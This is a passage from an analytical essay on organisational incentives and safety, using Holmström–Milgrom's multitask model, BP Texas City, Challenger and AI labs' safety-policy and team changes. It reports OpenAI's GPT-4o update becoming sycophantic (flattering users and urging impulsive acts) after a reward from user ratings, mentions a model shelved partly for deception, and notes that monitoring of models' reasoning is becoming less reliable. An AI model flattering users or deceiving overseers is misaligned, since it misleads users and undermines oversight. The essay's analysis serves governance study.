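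The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of conflict in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their model describes a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a much simplified version, an engineer has ten hours to divide between shipping and repair. Both are equally tiring, but shipping earns 10 per hour and repair earns 6. If the engineer spends *r* hours on repair, total pay is

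10(10 − *r*) + 6*r* = 100 − 4*r*

An hour of repair earns the engineer 4 less than an hour of shipping, so someone moved only by pay does no repair at all. A moderate rise in the repair rate doesn't change this. At 9 per hour, repair still earns 1 less than shipping, so the engineer still spends all ten hours on shipping. The engineer has no reason to prefer either task only if the two rates are equal.

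A firm could also pay 10 for repair, but it would need to measure the quality of repairs, which is harder than counting launches. If it pays for each finding closed, it will get many quick closures of easy findings. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer in this position may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, or even to pay a flat salary. For example, they noted that teachers may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

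Making repair a condition of release leads the engineer to do it, even though repair still pays 6 an hour and shipping pays 10. Suppose a product can launch only if the engineer spends two hours on repair for every eight on shipping, and the engineer earns nothing for work that never launches. Skipping the repair then earns 0, while doing both tasks earns 92 (8 × 10 + 2 × 6).

This works only if someone checks the repair. It also moves the pressure to the earlier decision about whether the finding should block the launch. The engineer earns 92 with the condition and 100 without it, and so has a reason to argue against blocking. Firms with strict release gates should therefore expect more disputes over how serious each finding is.

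People also care about the work itself, and Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for this, since its workers put in some effort without any bonus. Suppose the engineer's satisfaction from making a model safer is worth 7 in the first hour of repair, 5 in the second and 3 in the third. Repair is worthwhile as long as 6 plus the satisfaction exceeds the shipping rate of 10, so the engineer does two hours of it. If the firm raises the shipping rate to 14, the satisfaction would have to exceed 8, so the engineer does no repair. Caring about safety can lead the engineer to do some repair, but a large enough shipping bonus will outweigh it.

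Penalties can also weaken people's sense of duty. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they regarded lateness as something they could buy. An AI firm that charges a product team's budget for each overdue finding could see the same response.

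### What people in product roles report

Evidence from AI work fits parts of this model. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI or built it into products, and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain or Canada. Product managers set a team's priorities and allocate its resources, so earlier studies described them as the gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern changes a product.

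One interviewee, under the pseudonym Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae added that it is a disaster for a company to stop people from shipping without telling them how to move forward. Auditors can address that second complaint by stating in the finding what the team must do before it can launch, which makes the finding easier to accept than a refusal alone.

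In the survey, about 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsible use looks like. If nobody has defined responsible use, a manager can agree with every fact in a finding and still deny that it requires action.

Some interviewees assumed that another team was dealing with the matter. One, called Peter in the paper, said he trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. Smith and colleagues concluded that product managers see themselves as guardrails who uphold standards set by their superiors, rather than as gatekeepers. Engineers may then wait for the product manager to decide while the product manager waits for someone more senior, so a finding can reach all of them without anyone taking responsibility for fixing it.

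The survey asked which of eight responsible AI practices respondents carried out. About 47% took steps to protect data privacy, but only 25% audited generative AI tools and 14% ran adversarial tests such as red teaming. The researchers estimated how strongly each practice was associated with conditions at the respondent's workplace, after adjusting for firm size and industry.

| Condition at the workplace | Lowest odds ratio among the eight practices | Highest odds ratio |
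|---|---|---|
| Leaders have expressed commitment to responsible AI | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (data privacy) | 7.06 (training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 25% means odds of one to three. Multiplying these odds by 2.20 gives about 0.73, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. Someone who mistook 2.20 for a ratio of probabilities would calculate 55%. In general, an odds ratio *R* turns a starting probability *p* into

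*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)

Treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities causes a larger error as the ratio grows. Starting from a probability of 14%, an odds ratio of 14.44 gives a probability of about 70%, which is five times as likely. Multiplying 14% by 14.44 would give about 200%, which is impossible. The paper's abstract describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", but only the odds are that much higher. The estimate is imprecise because only about 43 respondents reported adversarial testing.

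Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with six of the eight practices, including audits. The two exceptions were protecting data privacy and building transparency, for example by documenting models. Both take little enough work that one person can do them without permission. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts, since a practice that takes little time away from shipping needs little reward.

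Like the safety climate surveys, this one cannot establish cause, because each respondent described both their workplace and their own practices at one time. Fewer than half of the respondents were product managers, and many worked in manufacturing or retail, which are very different from frontier AI development. The researchers also asked only whether people conducted audits, so the results do not show what happened to the findings.

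Outside pressure is another motive for acting on findings. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects in industry. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and misaligned incentives in organisations that reacted only to outside pressure. Such a firm treats a finding as urgent when a journalist or regulator is likely to ask about it, which may have little to do with how dangerous the flaw is.

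Publicity can also discourage a firm from looking for flaws. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws on work with 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in auditing. They did so partly to gather evidence that would help them argue for fairness work inside their companies. They also described obstacles, including the risk of bad publicity, as well as profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. A user's complaint can therefore give a manager reason to fix one flaw but also to avoid inviting more complaints.

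### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

Leaders who sincerely want safety can still reward the wrong thing. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it because their instruments did not show how high the liquid had risen. Flammable liquid escaped through an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people working in or near temporary trailers and injuring about 180 others.

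Managers had received warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, reported in 2007 that BP and the refinery's previous owner had passed up several chances to replace the stack with a flare, which burns escaping gas before it can build up. The refinery's manager had also asked consultants to survey the workforce shortly before the accident. Workers told them the company rewarded production and staying within budget above anything else, and many feared a catastrophe.

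A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007. It criticised BP's reliance on injury rates, which mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents. Failures of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained, have different causes, so better gloves and handrails don't prevent a tower from overfilling.

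Counting explosions would not have helped much either. A plant with a 1% chance of a major explosion each year has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for a decade. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, that chance is still about 82%. Leaders need measures that change before an accident, such as the number of overdue inspections or failed alarm tests.

The refinery's bonus plan reinforced the mistake. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the plan weighted cost at 50% and safety at only 10%, and it measured safety by the injury rate. BP could truthfully have said that its bonuses rewarded safety. The refinery recorded its lowest injury rate ever in the year before the explosion, even though workers died there that year.

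The Baker panel recommended that managers' pay depend partly on process safety, with indicators that covered both past failures and early warnings. This raises the problem Holmström and Milgrom identified, because a manager who loses money for overdue inspections may reclassify them. A sample check by someone outside the manager's control would reduce this temptation. An AI firm's auditors should therefore read the bonus formula as well as the safety policy and ask what the chosen measure would miss.

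### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI relied on the wrong measures in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened and why the company did not prevent it.

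OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers more than others so that the model learns to produce more of the rewarded kind. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

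Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and compared two versions in an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new model. Some of the staff said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose users' measured approval over its staff's impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

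The software developer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That seems right, though the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company cannot cancel every update that seems odd to a tester. But it could have delayed this one for a few days while someone worked out what was odd about it.

An internal auditor could also have found a gap before the update existed. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no pre-deployment test measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Like BP's leaders, OpenAI measured one kind of safety and had little information about another.

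The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Once it saw the problem, it acted quickly, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm and starting to restore the previous version on Monday. It also said it would change its review process so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and release some updates to volunteers first.

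In terms of the multitask model, OpenAI was adding a release condition for something it could not measure well. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly for deception, is consistent with that promise. A better test would be how often testers prevailed in launches since May 2025 where they objected but the numbers looked good.

### The dissolved safety teams at OpenAI

Holmström and Milgrom also argued that employers should give easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others, so that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks do not draw effort away from the rest. This supports having a separate safety team, an approach OpenAI has repeatedly moved away from since 2024.

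| Team | When it changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI reassigned its staff of about 25 after both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its leader resigned and other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Safety organisation | July 2026 | OpenAI put safety and research under one executive |
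| Preparedness | July 2026 | Leaders for separate risks took over its areas; OpenAI denies having disbanded it |

OpenAI has given fairly consistent reasons for moving safety work into research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reports that the company said it was integrating the Superalignment group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. In July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) also reports critics' response that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

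OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company says its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company described the changes as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The article also argues in favour of the changes, because warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers can raise a problem as it appears. But no single team then sees every risk.

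Mission Alignment arguably does not belong in a list of safety teams. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Moving seven people out of it may not have affected any model's safeguards. The end of AGI Readiness is also hard to interpret because its leader, Miles Brundage, did not say how most of the remaining staff would be redeployed (Fortune, 2024).

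A separate team does not guarantee much either, as the history of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. OpenAI founded the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to that share and that leaders routinely declined its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

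One of these people said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. The company was to provide it over four years, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. An auditor checking after ten months could not have told whether the company was behind. If the company had promised a specific number of chip-hours each quarter, the auditor could have checked whether it had provided them.

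The sources also told Kahn that after co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, the team had nobody with enough influence to get it computing power. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote on resigning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, with rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

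Neither structure is clearly better on this evidence. A separate team can protect its time but must ask others for resources and cooperation. An integrated team already has that cooperation, but its members may take on the launch targets of the people around them. Much depends on how OpenAI judges the executive who now runs both research and safety. If it judges that executive mainly on new models, the merger leaves one person facing the engineer's choice between 10 and 6.

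Frequent turnover does some harm under any structure, because people who know about unresolved problems leave their roles. OpenAI removed Preparedness's first head, Aleksander Mądry, from the role in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to healthcare work by April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The company hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026, and he moved to a narrower role about five months later. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other departures that summer, including those of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

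A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is only one person's account, but it suggests checking, after any reorganisation, who is now responsible for each of the old team's safety commitments and open findings.

### Whether leaders' calls to slow down affect decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared minimum safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. One of his reasons for caution was that the company's best method for monitoring its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

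In the same essay, Pachocki explained why slowing down is difficult. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thought the strongest argument for quickly training more intelligent models was the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Competition rewards a company in this position for putting releases ahead of repairs, much like the engineer who earns more for shipping than for fixing problems. Pachocki proposed safety standards that auditors or governments would enforce on every developer, which would work like a release gate for the whole industry.

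Such statements call for caution. An executive who expects no agreement can call for a collective slowdown at little risk, and one whose company is behind might profit if everyone slowed down. How much we can learn from a statement depends on how often insincere executives would make it too. Suppose that half of AI executives would delay a launch for safety. If 90% of them call for a slowdown, and so do 60% of the others, hearing the call raises the chance that an executive would delay a launch from 50% to 60%.

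Cancelling a profitable launch should count as stronger evidence of an executive's sincerity than writing an essay, because it gives up money. Suppose that in a given year half of sincere executives cancel such a launch, but only one in ten of the others does. Seeing a cancellation would then raise the chance that an executive is sincere from 50% to about 83%. These percentages are invented for illustration, and real executives don't divide into two types.

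OpenAI took several such actions in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access, then used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's training. TNW reports that in early August OpenAI slowed the development of its next model, whose hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. Pachocki's essay came after both decisions, so it cannot have caused them, though it may express the same priorities.

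Other evidence suggests that OpenAI is moving faster. In a post published with the essay, the company reported that experiments per researcher in mid-August were at their highest level since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It also stressed that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A company can run more experiments while delaying a release, and some of those experiments may concern safety. But Pachocki was worried about how fast companies increase the power of their models, and slower releases alone would not address that.

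A leader's statement could influence decisions lower down even if making it required no sacrifice. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that when leaders set expectations, everyone else is freer "to say the thing they're worried about". An engineer at OpenAI can now quote the chief scientist's essay when asking for another week of tests. If managers refuse anyway, staff will learn to ignore such essays.

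An internal auditor could test whether a leader's call for caution had changed anything by comparing records from before and after it.

| Record | Evidence that the statement mattered | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Leaders delay models with test results they would previously have accepted | Similar results lead to the same decisions as before |
| Computing budget | Monitoring and alignment teams receive a larger share | Leaders still decline the teams' requests |
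| Launch targets | Dates move when a serious finding arrives | Teams shorten the tests to keep the date |
| Bonuses and promotions | Managers who delay for a valid finding lose nothing | Those managers earn less or advance more slowly |

The comparison needs care, because a leader may make such a statement just after an incident, when the company would have become more cautious anyway. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI had reasons to slow down regardless of what Pachocki wrote. Evidence from a year or two later would be more convincing, when the incident is out of the news and a rival has just released a better model. If a product manager at OpenAI then delays a launch to repeat a flawed test, the auditor should check whether the delay affected that manager's next bonus.

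## How repeated exceptions weaken safety findings

A firm can close an audit finding either by repairing the system or by relaxing the standard. Relaxing the standard is sometimes right, because the first version may have been too strict. But a firm can also relax it a little after each departure that causes no visible harm, until the original problem no longer counts as a finding. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven people on board.

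### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built from steel segments. A rubber O-ring sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside, with a second ring in case the first failed. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) shows how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, responded as evidence against the design built up.

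| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A test shows that the joints open under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol expects no significant problem and keeps the design |
| November 1981 | Gas erodes a ring by 53 thousandths of an inch on the second flight | Flights continue |
| December 1982 | NASA accepts that the backup ring may not work | NASA waives its own rule requiring a backup |
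| February 1984 | Gas erodes two rings on one flight | Engineers calculate a maximum erosion of 90 thousandths and show that a ring still seals after losing 95 |
| January 1985 | Gas gets past several main rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol judges the condition "not desirable" but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring loses 171 thousandths and never seals, and gas also damages its backup | NASA imposes a launch constraint, then waives it for six flights in a row |

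The response in 1984 shows how engineers came to treat an anomaly as normal. They had found damage that the design did not allow for. They calculated how bad it could get, showed that a ring would survive slightly more than that, and cleared the next launch. After that, they expected erosion of up to 90 thousandths of an inch, which was about 5% below the level they had shown a ring could survive.

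When a ring lost nearly twice the supposed maximum, managers blamed a leak test that had missed a bad seal, and relied on a higher test pressure. That pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the gas. Damage in the rocket nozzle joints had already risen from 12% of flights to 56% after an earlier pressure increase, and it reached 88% after the next one.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problems as closed in the tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. NASA's managers later called that entry an error.

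On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers warned NASA by telephone that rubber seals more slowly when cold. They recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster manager disputed their reasoning, and another NASA official said he was "appalled". Thiokol's managers broke off to confer. One of them asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat", and they then approved the launch.

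Lund told the Presidential Commission that his company had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but the company could not do so.

They had better evidence than they realised. The managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without any clear pattern. They left out the flights without damage. When the commission added them, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

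(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%

The commission put the temperature of Challenger's joints at 31°F.

### Why nobody needed to act in bad faith

The product manager in the earlier example, who believed the tester but launched on time to keep a bonus, fits what sociologists call the "amoral calculator". This person knows an act breaks a rule or may hurt someone, but goes ahead because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan first assumed NASA's managers had behaved this way, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

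Vaughan changed her mind after studying the archives. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct. Engineers and managers had together come to believe that the risk was acceptable, and three things kept them from seeing that it was not.

The O-ring damage was easy to explain away. Everyone expected a new, reusable vehicle to come back with some wear, and many flights had none on the O-rings. When damage did appear, engineers found a local cause, fixed it, and often saw no damage on the next flight. If the rings had burned on every flight from the start, the warning would have been much harder to miss.

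NASA's working culture also reassured them. Managers worried about cost and schedule, but they also demanded numbers and followed procedure closely, and completing every required step made people more confident in the result. On the last evening, this rigour worked against caution because engineers who had seen black soot behind the rings could not quantify their concern, so it had little influence.

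Finally, people higher up knew mainly what the booster team told them. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could challenge only the analysis in front of them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the division of work hides information without anyone intending it. During the telephone conference, Thiokol's managers muted their line while they conferred, so NASA did not hear that the engineers still objected.

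Vaughan and the commission disagree about whether NASA's managers followed its rules. The commission found that NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that this had not happened. Vaughan concluded that the actions the commission treated as violations had followed NASA's procedures. Even if the commission is right, one missed report can't explain years of approvals by many different people.

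The two accounts call for different remedies. A larger fine or a smaller bonus may deter an amoral calculator, but it will not deter people who believe they are following the rules. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. She accepts that some people calculate, and still wants organisations to hold people responsible for harm. But if a firm replaces a manager without changing the targets and reporting lines, the next manager will face the same choices.

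Normalisation is in one way easier for an auditor to detect than calculation, because people who see nothing wrong have no reason to hide the evidence. NASA's engineers documented the damage flight by flight. But each approval looks reasonable beside the one before it, so an auditor who samples a single file may find nothing. The auditor needs to read the approvals for the same problem in order.

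### What a run of successes can prove

Challenger was the 25th shuttle flight, and the previous 24 had all returned safely. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest value of *p* that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The flight record alone could not rule out a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine flights, though the true rate could have been far lower.

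In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that risk estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The safe flights provided little evidence about which estimate was right.

| True chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
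| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 12% | 5% |

Someone who considered the engineers' and managers' figures equally likely before the first flight should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance of being right after the 24th. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure at 95% confidence from the flight record alone.

Counting only losses also ignores near misses. The rings had burned repeatedly, and Feynman argued that those flights were no more reassuring than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. The claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" rested on gas having eroded only a third as much of a ring as it could lose before failing. Feynman objected that a new bridge has no safety factor if its normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, because the design allowed for no cracks.

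The calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk. No earlier shuttle had flown with O-rings near 31°F, so the record was even weaker evidence about Challenger than the 12% suggests.

The same problem is worse for AI models. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe. If all ten were equally risky, the 95% upper limit on the risk would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% per release. In reality, each new model can do things the last one could not. Counting millions of conversations instead of ten releases gives much better evidence about everyday harms, but only weak evidence about a stronger model or an attack nobody has tried yet.

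### Whether AI companies show the same pattern

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies face the conditions that preceded Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes. They name four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like delay, so that people who urge caution have to prove their case.
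- **False assurance from past success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps information from people who could act on it.
- **Weakened oversight** occurs when the checkers come to trust the people they check.

Barkett and colleagues' best-supported claim about AI is that companies oversee themselves: they write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have complied. Anyone can confirm much of this by reading the frameworks. Their word "erosion" fits AI less well. Aviation had an established regulator whose independence could decline, while AI developers started with almost no oversight, and California, New York and the EU have begun to add some.

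There is also direct evidence of production pressure, such as the product managers who said their promotions depended on shipping. But Barkett and colleagues also call the shift in the burden of proof "structurally identical" to NASA's. The works they cite for this include a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, neither of which is a study of actual release decisions. The evidence from actual decisions is mixed. Testers' impression that something was off did not stop OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, but test results did stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

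Barkett and colleagues' evidence for structural secrecy comes largely from safety researchers who resigned and said their companies put products first. Those are complaints about priorities. If leaders heard a warning and rejected it, the problem was their judgement or incentives, and a better reporting channel would not have helped.

The evidence for false assurance is the weakest. Barkett and colleagues do not cite a release for which a firm cut its tests because the previous model had caused no disaster, which would be a convincing example. They mention the breach of Hugging Face, before which OpenAI had underestimated its model, but that could reflect overconfidence from past success or an ordinary misjudgement. Anthropic, by contrast, activated stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 as a precaution, although no disaster had forced it to and its tests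 had not settled whether the safeguards were necessary.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI companies are in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared singly in the historical cases now appear together. But several of them already appeared together in the Challenger case. Vaughan found both production pressure and structural secrecy, Feynman described false assurance, and the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference.

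The choice of cases also invites hindsight bias, as does blaming accidents on safety culture. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. If 80% of organisations under competitive pressure had all four mechanisms, three picked at random would all have them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), even if the mechanisms had nothing to do with accidents. Studying only disasters is the same mistake NASA's managers made when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings.

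Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in all five industries it covered, including nuclear power, healthcare and rail. This makes it more plausible that AI companies have the problem too, but it isn't evidence that the problem will lead them to a disaster.

The paper admits that "consistency is not proof". To get better evidence, it proposes that researchers read successive versions of a company's safety policy and compare the dates of changes with outside events. Changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, but if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive.

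### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

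| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever its safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities | When it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or when all rivals with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for training and release | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
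| Reporting on overall risk | No regular schedule of risk reports | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The new promises to delay in Version 3.0 do not cover a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards, which is when keeping such a promise would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The old promise already had an exception. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 made an exception for rivals' behaviour part of the main rule.

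Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that announced the change. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly in a political climate that favoured growth. Third, one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

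The policy also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI lab worthless. He thought the claim that Anthropic had weakened its commitments because of competition was oversimplified but not wrong.

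Only the first of Anthropic's three reasons is about safety evidence, and it does not justify dropping the promise. If tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a company that requires proof of safety should become more cautious, as Anthropic did in 2025. The inconclusive tests do explain why the company struggled to persuade others to act. The case for dropping the promise depends on the other two reasons and on competition, so by Barkett and colleagues' test, the revision looks more like drift than learning.

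Anthropic's revision still differs from what happened at NASA. NASA kept its rule and waived it flight after flight. Anthropic changed its rule in public, and wrote that the situation it feared, having to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. The revision deliberately weakened a commitment, and people can judge that choice on its merits without calling it normalisation.

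The greater danger of drift lies in how Anthropic applies the new text, which allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that the other four create most of the risk, while the total is about 5%. Rivals' behaviour then becomes the baseline, much as earlier flights did at NASA. Anthropic has limited this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report in which the argument plays a major role. The company must also discuss the overall risk from the industry.

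### Telling a justified update from drift

An auditor can ask the same questions about any relaxed standard, whether it is a published policy or an exception for one product.

| Question | O-rings at NASA | Anthropic's 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The booster manager, who was responsible for having the boosters ready | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust |
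| What prompted the change? | Damage worse than engineers had predicted | Unclear tests, slow governments and competition |
| Did the firm set the conditions for a change beforehand? | No, it raised the limit after seeing the damage | Only partly, in the footnote about rivals |
| Would the firm have accepted the new rule at the start? | No, the design allowed for no erosion | Probably not as the general rule |
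| Who could see the change? | Senior managers did not know about the six waivers | Anyone |

The most useful question is whether the firm would have accepted the current exception at the start, because this removes the effect of small steps. NASA would surely have refused a 1977 proposal to fly the shuttle with O-rings that sometimes burned through. A "no" does not prove drift, since the firm may have learned something in between. The auditor should then ask what it learned, and whether this would also have persuaded someone with no interest in the launch date.

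Writing down the conditions for an exception in advance makes this easier. Before it sees any results, a firm could decide to relax a particular test only if two outside teams find that the test raises false alarms. Barkett and colleagues also recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of models, so that people treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof". They suggest that before each launch, staff imagine that it has gone badly and work out which decisions could have led to that outcome.

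A single revision rarely shows whether a safety policy is becoming stricter or looser. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between full tests of its models from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval pushed teams to favour frequent tests. The same revision tightened the policy in another respect by adding a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions after version 3.0. It publishes marked-up comparisons for several of its smaller revisions but lists none for version 3.0, so an auditor would have to compare that version with its predecessor by hand.

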